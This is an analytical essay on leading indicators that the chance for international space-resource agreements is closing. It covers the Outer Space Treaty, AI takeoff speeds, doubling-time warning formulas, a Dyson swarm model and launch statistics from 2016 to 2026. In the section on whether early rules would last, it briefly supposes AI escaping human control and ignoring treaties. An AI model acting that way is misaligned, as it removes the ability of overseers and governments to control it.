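# Leading indicators that the window for space resource agreements is closing

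## Who may take space resources, and why AI could set a deadline

Space resources are material and energy beyond Earth that people could take and use, such as ice near the Moon's poles, metals in asteroids and sunlight in space. People have used very little of this so far. Spacecraft run on sunlight, and a few missions have brought back rock and dust for study. There is little law on space resources, most of it from the 1960s and 1970s, and governments disagree about what it permits.

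Some writers on AI and the long-term future think this disagreement has a deadline. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that works on the arrival of very advanced AI. Jordan Stone, who has a background in astrobiology and is listed as a visiting scholar at Forethought, has worked on the space side of it. These writers expect that AI could make large-scale industry in space possible, and they worry that whoever builds it first will have little reason to bargain afterwards. On this view, the window is the period in which the main parties can still reach an agreement on space resources and have reason to keep it. Anyone who takes the idea seriously will want leading indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as the mass launched each year, that change before the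 window closes.

### What the law allows

The basic law on space resources is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whose parties include the United States, Russia and China. Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires that they benefit all countries. Article II bars every country from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether it does so by declaring sovereignty, by using or occupying the place, or in some other way. Neither article mentions extraction. A state plainly cannot annex a lunar crater, but whether a company may dig ice out of it and sell it is disputed. The company's private status does not settle the question, because governments are responsible under international law for what their companies do in space.

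Supporters of extraction often compare it with fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch even though nobody owns the water. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, rejects that kind of reading, arguing that extraction implies ownership or a license and that Article II rules out appropriation by use as well as by declared sovereignty. It also points out that there is no clear legal basis for deciding between two firms that want the same part of an asteroid. The wording of Article II does not seem to settle whether extraction is allowed. It also sets no threshold, so a government that accepts the use of a few tonnes of lunar ice for drinking water has no obvious clause to cite if it later objects to somebody mining a whole asteroid.

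In 1979, states tried to improve on the existing rules with the Moon Agreement, which treats the Moon's natural resources as a common heritage. Its parties undertake to set up an international regime once exploitation is about to become feasible, which is a kind of deadline. Few states joined. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the agreement's resource rules as fairly demanding and notes that the biggest space powers stayed out.

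Individual governments then began to write their own rules. A 2015 United States law lets American companies own what they extract, but not the asteroid or other body it comes from, as the Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* explains. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws with a similar purpose. The Artemis Accords, principles for activity on the Moon and beyond that NASA launched under the first Trump administration, support the same reading. Their signatories, which number more than 50 according to the Carnegie Council, affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

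China and Russia are not among them. They have announced their own lunar research program, and since 2011 an American law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from cooperating with bodies tied to the Chinese government. The one forum that includes everybody is the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where a working group is slowly discussing draft principles on resources.

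An American company therefore has permission from its own government, and the acceptance of several dozen others, for an activity that no treaty with broad membership regulates. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a Cambridge working paper, compares this situation with the age of the East India Companies and argues that firms at a frontier can gain market power and exploit legal ambiguity while the line between public and private authority blurs. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning, because the trading companies acted before the law was settled and states had to deal later with what the companies had become.

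### Fast and slow takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability and output. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, while a slow one takes a decade or more and has intermediate stages that outsiders can see.

A fast takeoff is usually expected to come from software. If AI systems take over AI research, better systems could produce still better ones without more computer chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power that experiments need, and concluded that a runaway loop could probably happen despite both. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord is more cautious about the extreme case,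 in which growth heads for infinity at a finite date. This requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero, which Ord finds harder to achieve than recent economic models would suggest.

The argument about space does not depend on the software loop, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even if the loop never starts and computing power stops growing. This would count as a slow takeoff under the definition above, despite the rapid progress.

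Software can also advance well ahead of industry. Mines and power stations take time to build, and other people can see them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that governments will have more ways to regulate an industrial expansion than a software one, at least early on.

### The argument for a deadline

Once an AI system can plan, operate robots and manage supply chains as well as human experts, a space industry run mostly by machines becomes conceivable. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), this is because machines do not need air or a mild climate and can tolerate a long start-up period. During that period, they import precise, valuable parts from Earth and get most of their material from the ground around them. As they make more of their own parts, they need fewer deliveries, until the industry's growth depends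 mainly on its own output rather than on rockets.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* treats this as a gradual process, which matters for bargaining. While a lunar factory still needs bearings and computer chips from Earth, whoever controls those shipments can stop it from growing.

The next claim is that an early starter could outgrow everyone else. There is certainly room. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an economy that began with as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth could double about 31 times before it used all of it. What a head start is worth depends on how fast the doubling goes. Suppose that two parties grow at the same steady rate and one starts earlier. The leader's advantage is then

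advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

A party with a one-year lead has twice the follower's capacity if capacity doubles every year, 16 times if it doubles every three months, and 4,096 times if it doubles every month. A year's delay is a minor setback in the first case but probably rules out parity in the last. If both parties grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If growth speeds up, the ratio rises even though both follow the same path, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. It can fall if the leader runs short of something the follower still has.

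MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a historical parallel. It grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly through better military technology, and it still draws strength from that land. This is decent evidence that seized resources can outlast the advantage that won them, but weaker evidence about speed, since the expansion took about three and a half centuries and gave rivals plenty of time to respond. Taking asteroids would also be harder to resist because it would displace nobody. A country that did so could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer in absolute terms. This explains the interest in law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if an exclusive grab clearly broke an international rule.

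In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish soft lock-out, in which the leader occupies scarce assets such as the best lunar sites or orbital bands, from hard lock-out, in which it uses force, for instance by shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. They put the chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead at about 85 percent, and the chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage at about 5 percent. These estimates are judgments, but they come from people who take the threat seriously, and they suggest that permanent lock-out is unlikely. A recoverable lead could still be enough to spoil a negotiation if the leader expects to hold it for decades.

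Some of the disagreement may also come from people using "first mover" to mean different things. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain that military planners often use the term without defining it and assume that moving first brings an advantage. Landing first, extracting resources first and reaching self-sustaining growth first are different achievements, and the arithmetic above applies only to the last.

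The third part of the argument is that a deal may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will come out ahead, a period for which MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow the phrase "veil of ignorance." They imagine the United States and China before either has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all later power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Both options give the same share on average, so this preference depends on diminishing returns, with the first fifth worth more than the last. For example, if having everything is worth 1 and value rises with the square root of one's share, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one country has won the race, it no longer has this reason to share, because it would be giving up part of what it already has.

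The assumption that space resources have diminishing returns is probably the weakest part of the argument. It holds for parties that mainly want security and wealth, because a fifth of the Sun's output is about 400 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and it is hard to say what a country would do with more. But governments also care about their position relative to rivals, and the assumption holds much less well for parties that want supremacy. A state that wants above all to be stronger than its competitor would not be satisfied with a fifth if the competitor held the other four fifths.

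Ignorance can also discourage negotiation. MacAskill observes that the relevant parties do not seriously discuss rules for large-scale expansion, presumably because they think it is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that this remoteness could help, since governments may concede more readily on matters that seem far off, but acknowledges that this is not obviously true in practice. The best time to negotiate would be after the parties come to believe that the gains are real but before they know who will get them, and that period could be short.

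If all this is right, rules should be in place before the industry develops. Treaties take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. They also expect early decisions about asteroid mining to set precedents for far larger uses, and in 2025 they thought major new space agreements were likely by around 2027. The rules could be simple. Governments could agree on a limit that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's, or on temporary rules that lapse unless the parties renew them. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, which began with interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements opened after five years, and the agreements came into force four years later. Starting with provisional terms helped win over countries other than the United States.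 In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill proposes an even simpler step, a shared understanding of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" is clearly illegal.

### Whether early rules would last

The main doubt about space resource agreements is that they would not bind anyone once transformative AI exists. Carson Ezell, who has planned research on governance in space, concedes a high probability that specific regulations made before then will not matter very much, especially in the worst scenarios. There are three likely reasons for this doubt. If AI escapes human control, it will not follow the Artemis Accords. If it stays under control and gives wise advice, governments can use it to write better rules than today's diplomats could. And if one country comes out far ahead, it can outgrow the other signatories and ignore a treaty. Some would add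 that the contest will be over on Earth before space matters.

Existing law gives the doubt some support. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) no longer trust Cold War safeguards to work. The treaty has lasted for nearly 60 years, but in that time no one has been able to extract space resources on a scale worth fighting over. It also provides no means of settling disputes.

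Defenders of early rules reply that the doubt applies only to extreme cases. AI could be good enough to build mines and factories while several rival governments still control it, and none of them would let it dictate a settlement. Those governments would start from the institutions and physical positions they already had, such as a base at the lunar pole, even if someone had devised a better theory of property. Ezell likewise expects parts of the framework to survive, along with the values of the leading actors in space, and so favors scalable mechanisms over detailed regulation. 80,000 Hours mentions the United States Constitution, which has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold. That is a somewhat favorable example, since the Constitution came with courts and a government to enforce it.

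A critic can answer that if early positions in space become permanent, early positions in everything else presumably do too, including armies and dictatorships. The urgent problem would then be AI itself, and the rules for asteroids would be a detail. This objection has some merit. It shows that rules for space compete for attention with more pressing work, though not that they are useless.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that promises to share power are very hard to make credible, and they hope that AI will help, for example through automated systems that verifiably hold both sides to a treaty. No one has shown that such a system could restrain a state with a commanding lead. Without one, an early agreement has to rely on terms that the leader still finds worth keeping, or on other parties who can penalize it for breaking them. Those parties' ability to penalize the leader weakens as its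 industry stops needing anything from Earth.

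## What closes the window, and how early a signal must come

An agreement on space resources needs parties that want it, governments free to sign it, and a way to hold everyone to it. The window closes when any one of these is lost for good, and each loss would have different visible signs.

### How the chance of a deal could end

The window may close because the leading country no longer gains from a deal. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) treats half of world output as the important threshold. A country below it cannot simply walk away, because the others can trade among themselves and form the larger economy. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, a country above the threshold can refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which gives it a strong alternative to any agreement. The United States produces about a quarter of world output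 today. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

Space matters here because a lead on Earth may be temporary. The leader eventually runs out of new technology to discover, and other countries catch up. If the leader took the solar system's resources while it still had, say, 90 percent of world output, its lead would become permanent.

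As the window closes, the leader's share of output, or of industrial capacity in space, would climb toward half, its need for foreign parts would fall, and its diplomats might lose interest in terms they had once proposed. Davidson is most unsure whether rivals would copy the technology fast enough to keep up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and competing American AI companies would want to sell to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would drop sharply in a takeoff lasting a few months, because no human would hold the sensitive knowledge any more. The speed of copying is therefore worth tracking separately, because the leader still has a reason to bargain if rivals can reproduce its robots within months.

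A deal can also fail when no country is far ahead. Companies that have paid for mines and governments that occupy good sites stand to lose from new rules and may have enough influence to block them. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) give this as one reason to reserve seven-eighths of the solar system early. They think governments may find it far easier to accept limits in principle now than after vested interests have formed and opportunities have begun to shrink.

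The evidence of this kind of closure would be licenses, permanent equipment at contested sites, loans secured on future output and, later, requests from delegations to exempt existing operations. None of this requires launching much mass, and a single firm with rights to the best ice deposit could matter more than a thousand tonnes of satellites. This kind of closure is probably the easiest to undo, since states have sometimes reopened agreements to satisfy such interests.

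Finally, the parties may want a deal and be free to sign one, but have no way to enforce it. To enforce a deal, they must be able to detect breaches and punish them. The November 2026 podcast notes in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter list jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways rivals might resist an American attempt to lock them out of space. Most of these work best against satellites near Earth or rockets leaving it, and would do much less against a factory in the asteroid belt that makes its own parts.

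Signs that an agreement was becoming unenforceable would include deliveries from Earth shrinking relative to what the space industry makes for itself, operators refusing inspection, and one party gaining the ability to stop another's launches. In the extreme case, the first project to build superintelligence would lock everyone else out, a scenario that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* presents as speculative. But enforcement could also fail between two evenly matched countries if neither could check what the other was building.

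### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists took up a similar problem in the 1930s. During a sharp contraction of the American economy, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, prepared a list for the Treasury Secretary of statistics that might show when the contraction was about to end. Mitchell and Burns, in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938, reprinted 1961), examined the timing of 487 series at past recoveries, picked out 71 that looked fairly reliable, and narrowed these to the 21 they trusted most. The list came out in May 1938, and the recovery began in June. According to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, the first signs of recovery appeared in the leading indicators Mitchell and Burns had chosen. Klein and Moore (1982), in *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting*, describe the system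 that grew out of this work as widely used, with monthly figures available since 1961.

The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) defines three types of indicator. Leading indicators help forecast turning points in business activity, coincident indicators define them, and lagging indicators confirm them.

For space resources, a test in which machines repair one another without human help would probably be a leading indicator. A collapse in deliveries from Earth to a growing lunar industry would coincide with the loss of one means of enforcement. A government might formally withdraw from talks only after it had stopped needing them. How an indicator is classified depends on what it is meant to warn of. A large mining license could come decades before any country can ignore the others, but at about the same time that the interests that block a deal emerge.

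An indicator can give a false alarm, by signalling an event that doesn't happen, or a missed alarm, by failing to signal one that does. The Conference Board, a business research group, compiles a leading index for the United States from ten components. From the summer of 2022 the index signalled a recession, but none had come by February 2024, when Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reported that the signal had ended. The index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, but the Conference Board explained that six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The recession of early 2020 illustrates a missed alarm. A pandemic caused it, and records of factory orders or working hours could not have given much notice of a pandemic.

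A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Economists can measure this trade-off for recession indicators because recessions recur. The window for space resource agreements may close only once, so nobody can test an indicator against earlier closings, and the case for using one has to rest on an explanation of how the window would close. A false alarm wastes diplomatic effort and makes the next warning less believable, while a missed warning could mean permanently losing the chance to reach an agreement. This seems to favor acting on fairly weak signals when the action takes little effort, such as opening talks on provisional rules.

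### How much warning a signal gives

Suppose that a quantity x, such as the mass of machinery working on the Moon, doubles every d years, and that the window closes when x reaches K. The number of doublings left is log2(K/x), so

warning time = d × log2(K/x).

A signal at 1 percent of K leaves 6.6 doublings before K is reached, because 2^6.6 is about 100. That gives 6.6 years of warning if the doubling time is one year, 20 months if it is three months, and under 7 months if it is one month.

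Whether these figures leave enough time depends on how long negotiations take. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, whose permanent agreements took four years to negotiate even among countries that were already partners. Assuming five years for space resources is therefore not pessimistic. On that assumption, a signal at 1 percent leaves about a year and a half to spare if doublings are yearly, but comes more than three years too late if they happen every three months.

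Elvis and Milligan propose a later "tripwire," at one-eighth of the solar system's usable material, when three doublings remain before everything is in use. They assume growth of 3.5 percent a year, which doubles use every 20 years and leaves 60 years to adapt. They considered an earlier tripwire but worried about being accused of crying wolf, since small errors in the growth rate compound. After a century, an economy growing at 3 percent a year is 19 times larger, and one growing at 3.5 percent is 31 times larger. A tripwire at one-eighth is sensible for an economy that doubles every 20 years, but it would be much too late for one that doubles every month, because only three months would remain to adapt.

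| Doubling time | Warning from a signal at one-eighth of K | Warning from a signal at 1 percent of K | Share of K at which a signal gives five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 6.6 years | about 3 percent |
| 3 months | 9 months | 20 months | about one part in a million |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6.6 months | about one part in 10^18 |

The last column is easier to grasp as a mass. Suppose that the window closes when one party has a million tonnes of self-expanding machinery in space, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. To get five years' notice, an observer would have to raise the alarm at about 31,000 tonnes if the machinery doubles every year, about one tonne if it doubles every three months, and less than a microgram if it doubles every month.

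A space industry will start from a seed factory, the first set of machines sent from Earth. A 100-tonne seed factory would need about 13 doublings to reach a million tonnes. This would take 13 years with yearly doublings, a little over three years with three-month doublings, and 13 months with monthly ones. In the two faster cases, a signal on the day the factory starts work would come too late for a five-year negotiation.

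Signals of scale, measured in tonnes, watts or dollars, can therefore give adequate warning only if growth is slow. If growth is fast, the warning has to come from signals of capability, meaning evidence that somebody could build and run the seed factory even though nobody has yet. One example would be tests on Earth of machines that run a mine unattended. False alarms are more likely with such evidence, because a demonstration shows that something is possible but not when anyone will pay for it.

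In this formula, a tenfold error in K shifts the answer by 3.3 doublings. This is tolerable if each doubling takes a month but serious if it takes a year. An error in d changes the whole answer proportionally. Infrequent statistics also add error. With monthly doublings, a figure published once a year can be too low by a factor of 4,096 just before the next one comes out.

Forethought estimates that physical capital would double in about a year once AI can match humans generally, and considers a doubling time of weeks plausible at the limits of technology. If both are right, the doubling time will shrink along the way, and the formula will give too much warning. The same analysis illustrates accelerating growth with a curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On that curve,

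warning time = 2d × (1 − x/K),

where d is the length of the next doubling. If the next doubling takes a year, a signal at 1 percent of K gives just under two years, compared with 6.6 under steady growth. Moving the signal back to a millionth of K hardly helps, because the total can never exceed twice the length of the next doubling. Bottlenecks would work the other way. Shortages of parts or power could slow growth and give negotiators longer than a simple projection suggests.

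### The Dyson swarm as a test case

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how long it might take to build one by dismantling Mercury, as part of an argument about why people see no sign of alien civilizations. Their model begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors turn a third of the energy they catch into usable power, and a tenth of that power launches material into space. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put in the right orbit. These then supply power for more mining. In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days.

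Stone, who uses the model to argue that a small lead could become a very large one, reports that 99 percent of the material is mined in the last 4 of those 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that most of it is mined then, but Stone's figure fits their assumptions. The finished swarm has an area of about 4.2 × 10^22 square meters, which is 55 doublings from one square kilometer. Over 31 years, each doubling takes just under seven months, or nearly eight if we add the five years that the last batch spends in processing. At either rate, the last four years contain six or seven doublings and account for 98 or 99 percent of the mining.

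This agrees with the warning-time formula. An observer who raised the alarm when 1 percent of Mercury was gone would have about four years left, so a five-year negotiation that began then would end after the whole planet was gone.

Mercury's destruction is a poor marker for when the window closes, though. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. On the paper's assumptions, the swarm would pass that level after roughly a decade, when it was less than a trillionth of its final size and Mercury still looked untouched. Stone makes a similar point about a later stage: a swarm at 0.1 percent of its full size has already used at least 80 percent of its construction time. If rivals had nothing comparable, the swarm's owner could lose its reason to bargain many years before Mercury visibly changed.

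Heat is a good physical reason to doubt the 31-year figure. *Eternity in six hours* has the collectors beam their power back to Mercury, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates how hot that would make the planet. With the Sun's full output, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while even the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000. Growth would hit this limit after about two decades, and the rest of the disassembly would take decades to millennia longer than planned.

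This undermines the schedule for a complete swarm but matters much less for bargaining. At 2,000 kelvin, near the melting points of Mercury's rock and iron, the planet could still radiate about 7 × 10^19 watts, over three million times the power humanity uses. Heat would therefore stop the swarm's owner only after the owner had outgrown everyone on Earth. Builders could also turn to asteroids, which are spread out and shed heat more easily.

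### The disputed doubling time and the cost of catching up

Stone thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take between 20 and 60 years to finish. In an online comment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked where this confidence came from and argued that construction could be much faster. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10^23 kilograms, so a starting colony of 10^9 kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to match that. If the colony doubled every month, this would take about four years.

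Stone conceded that the range was a subjective opinion and called the model's five-year construction time "extremely conservative," mistakenly describing it as essentially the doubling time. Five years is the delay before new collectors start operating, and in that time each square kilometer of existing collectors can launch enough material for several hundred more. If the swarm doubled only every five years, 55 doublings would take about 275 years instead of 31.

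The correction weakens Kokotajlo's objection but doesn't remove it. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to one would still cut the 31 years to less than five. The educational video channel Kurzgesagt also counts about 60 doublings and suggests that the work could be finished within a decade if collectors take a month to build, but it draws on the same paper, so it isn't independent support. Nobody in the exchange showed that monthly doubling is achievable. Stone expects some scarce input to set the limit, perhaps the materials for onboard computers or the argon for thrusters.

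Stone's estimates of the cost of catching up depend on the same rate. Four years after the leader's first collectors start the feedback loop, the total collector area is about 80 times larger, and after five years about 150 times larger. To catch up immediately, a rival would need an initial investment larger by the same factor. If the leader had spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion. These figures imply that the area doubles roughly every eight months, close to the rate in the Mercury model. At that rate, a ten-year delay would raise the cost to about $16 trillion.

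The $500 million is an example, not an engineering estimate, and a large government could find $40 billion. Stone worries more that building and launching so much equipment might take too long. But the calculation leaves out any benefit to the follower of starting later. A rival that could copy the leader's designs, or buy better machines than the leader began with, would need to spend less.

Kokotajlo also doubts that anyone would get a long head start. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth, and everyone with the technology would be racing to grow. A one-year gap would be decisive, so nobody would choose to wait a year. Stone answered that a weaker country might focus on space while stronger ones were busy competing on Earth, or might build slowly and secretly from existing asteroid mines. Thin collectors turned the right way would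 be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth, and some asteroids spend long periods behind the Sun. Even so, Stone puts the chance of concealing such a project at only about 20 percent, and then only for a short time.

Another commenter thought secrecy was less plausible, because most of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Developing it quickly would take a coordinated research program larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide. If so, rivals are more likely to be warned by the years of engineering before the first factory launches than by anything they could later see near the Sun.

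## Launch mass

Any industry on the Moon or among the asteroids has to begin with machinery from Earth, so launch statistics are an obvious place to look for early warning. The usual measure is upmass, the mass of spacecraft launched in a given period, not counting the rockets. It is more informative than the number of launches, because one rocket may carry a shoebox-sized satellite and the next a spacecraft of many tonnes. The two can even move in opposite directions. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, orbital launches worldwide rose from 79 to 82 while upmass fell by 14 percent, according to *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026) by BryceTech, a consulting firm that tracks the space industry.

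Launch capacity and price can change before upmass does. Capacity is the mass that the available rockets and pads could launch in a year if fully used, and price per kilogram is what a customer pays for launch. A fall in price could make a lunar factory affordable years before anyone built one. But price is hard to observe, because most of the mass launched today consists of satellites that SpaceX, the American company that dominates the launch business, builds and launches for itself. No outside customer pays for those launches.

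Mining depends most directly on the mass delivered beyond Earth orbit, where the ice and metal are. BryceTech sorts its totals by launch provider, type of operator and size of spacecraft, but does not show how much of that mass goes beyond Earth orbit. Total upmass is therefore an indirect measure that mainly shows how heavily rockets are being used, which matters because the same rockets could later carry mining equipment.

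### Upmass since 2016

The world launched 10,187 tonnes of spacecraft from 2016 to 2025, including 2,711 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total, in 2025 alone, according to BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (2026). The report shows that the growth came from broadband constellations, large groups of satellites such as SpaceX's Starlink that provide internet access from low orbit. They made up none of the mass launched in 2018 and 79 percent of it in 2025. The earlier yearly totals in this table are calculated from BryceTech's figures for the number of small satellites, their average mass and their share of all mass launched.

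| Year | Upmass (tonnes, rounded) | Share in broadband constellations | Everything else (tonnes, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 350 | 0 percent | 350 |
| 2019 | 410 | 8 percent | 370 |
| 2021 | 730 | 41 percent | 430 |
| 2022 | 1,030 | 51 percent | 500 |
| 2023 | 1,490 | 71 percent | 430 |
| 2024 | 2,150 | 74 percent | 560 |
| 2025 | 2,710 | 79 percent | 570 |

Total upmass rose nearly eightfold in nine years, doubling about every three years. About nine-tenths of the increase was for internet service, so the total alone could be mistaken for a sign that humanity was rapidly moving into space. The last column, which covers crew capsules, space station supplies, military satellites, weather satellites and every probe to the Moon or the planets, rose by only about 60 percent, a doubling time of roughly 13 years.

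Growth has since slowed. Upmass was 647 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026, and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) gives 733 tonnes for the second. The first-half total was about 1,380 tonnes, roughly 6 percent more than the 1,296 tonnes a year earlier. At that rate, upmass would take about 11 years to double instead of three.

The second quarter was 2 percent below the same quarter of 2025, but the dip is weak evidence of a decline. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) attributes it to the schedules of a handful of commercial constellations and reports no sign of a weaker market. Changes in satellite design also distort the figures. The number of small satellites launched rose by 60 percent in 2025, but upmass rose by only about 26 percent, partly because SpaceX went back to a lighter Starlink model.

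SpaceX's plan to replace Falcon 9, the rocket that now carries most of its satellites, with the much bigger Starship may cause a larger distortion. *SpaceX Introduces New Louisiana Starbase* (2026) reports that the company flew its last planned Falcon 9 Starlink mission from Florida in August 2026, before Starship had reached orbit. Upmass could easily dip during the changeover and then jump. The new Starlink satellites also provide more network capacity per tonne, so the company could expand its network while launching less mass. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reports SpaceX's claim that the 26 satellites on one Starship flight add as much capacity as roughly ten Falcon 9 launches.

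Figures from different sources are not directly comparable either. In the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, SpaceX said it had launched more than 80 percent of all mass each year since 2023, or about 7,400 tonnes in total, as Fortune (2026) reported. BryceTech's figures for all providers worldwide from 2023 through March 2026 total only about 7,000 tonnes. Presumably SpaceX counts something that BryceTech leaves out, or its tonnage covers a longer period. Combining the two sources in one series would therefore create a false jump in launch mass.

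### What Starship has carried so far

The case for expecting a sharp rise in upmass rests mostly on Starship, a two-stage rocket that SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. The current version, V3, is meant to carry up to 100 tons to low Earth orbit, according to The Space Review. Both the booster and the upper stage are supposed to fly back to the launch site, where a tower catches them with mechanical arms.

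All 13 Starship test flights from April 2023 through the summer of 2026 were suborbital. V3 first flew in May 2026, on flight 12. The booster lost an engine during ascent, could not relight enough of the others, and fell uncontrolled into the Gulf of Mexico (Astronomy, *SpaceX launches Starship test flight 'lucky number 13'*). Flight 14 reached orbit on September 28 and released 26 Starlink satellites, but SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine had shut down early during ascent (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return*, 2026).

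Flight 15, on November 13, released another 26 satellites. The launch tower caught the upper stage when it returned after about 22 and a half hours, the first such catch from orbit. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that the booster was also supposed to return but came down at sea. Smith's *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX has caught boosters three times, on flights 5, 7 and 8, but that all were an older version. Two of them flew again.

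Starship has so far carried well under 100 tonnes. Flight 12 carried roughly 44 tonnes on its suborbital path, in 22 satellites and dummy satellites of about two tonnes each. If the 26 satellites on each of flights 14 and 15 weighed about the same, each flight put about 52 tonnes into orbit. V3 may be able to lift more, since SpaceX may have left margin on early flights, but calculations based on 100 tonnes assume a capacity that it has not yet demonstrated.

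SpaceX aims to launch Starship flight 16 no earlier than December 16, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). That would be 33 days after flight 15, the shortest gap between two missions so far. At that rate, Starship would fly 11 times a year and, at 52 tonnes per flight, add about 570 tonnes, or a fifth of the total mass launched in 2025. This would be useful, but well below the growth that Falcon 9 has already produced.

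### The planned launch rate and its limits

On an earnings call in August 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Starship would "probably a year from now" make at least one flight a day, according to Wall's *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)* (2026). Getting from a flight every 33 days to one every day by August 2027 would mean halving the gap between flights about every seven weeks. Musk has also spoken of more than 30 launches a day by 2030, or over 10,000 a year, according to Starlust's *Starbase Louisiana* (2026). With full loads, those launches would carry a million tonnes a year, which would require upmass to double every seven months from its 2025 level.

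The company's permit applications are more modest, though still very ambitious. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, currently allows 25 Starship launches a year from SpaceX's base in southern Texas. SpaceX has asked for up to 100 a year in a first phase and 456 a year in a second, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. Second-phase launches would take place only on weekdays, at a rate of nearly two a day.

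At 100 tonnes a flight, 456 flights would lift 45,600 tonnes a year, about 17 times the mass launched in 2025 and more than four times the total for the decade before 2026. Reaching that level would take four doublings, or about 12 years at the average pace since 2016. At 52 tonnes a flight, the total would be 23,700 tonnes, still nearly nine times the 2025 figure.

To get from the request to the tonnage, SpaceX must solve several problems, the most basic of which is reuse. A Starship has 33 engines on the booster and six on the upper stage. If SpaceX threw the rockets away, 456 flights a year would use up almost 18,000 engines. The company therefore has to recover both stages and fly them again within days, many times over. It has now caught one upper stage from orbit but has yet to catch a V3 booster.

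Licensing is behind Musk's forecast. Besides the 25 launches a year in Texas, the FAA's *SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Project at Kennedy Space Center Launch Complex 39A* covers up to 44 a year from a Florida pad. The Independent reports plans for up to 76 a year from another pad nearby, subject to an FAA review. The three add up to 145 a year, or 146 by the count in NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026). Daily flights would require two and a half times as many launches.

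The Texas request for 456 is at the first stage of environmental review, with public comments due by December 7, 2026. For the first Florida pad, the FAA gave notice of its review in May 2024 and was still moving toward approval about 20 months later, in January 2026. At that pace, the Texas request would reach the same stage in mid-2028. The FAA warns that completing a review does not guarantee a license.

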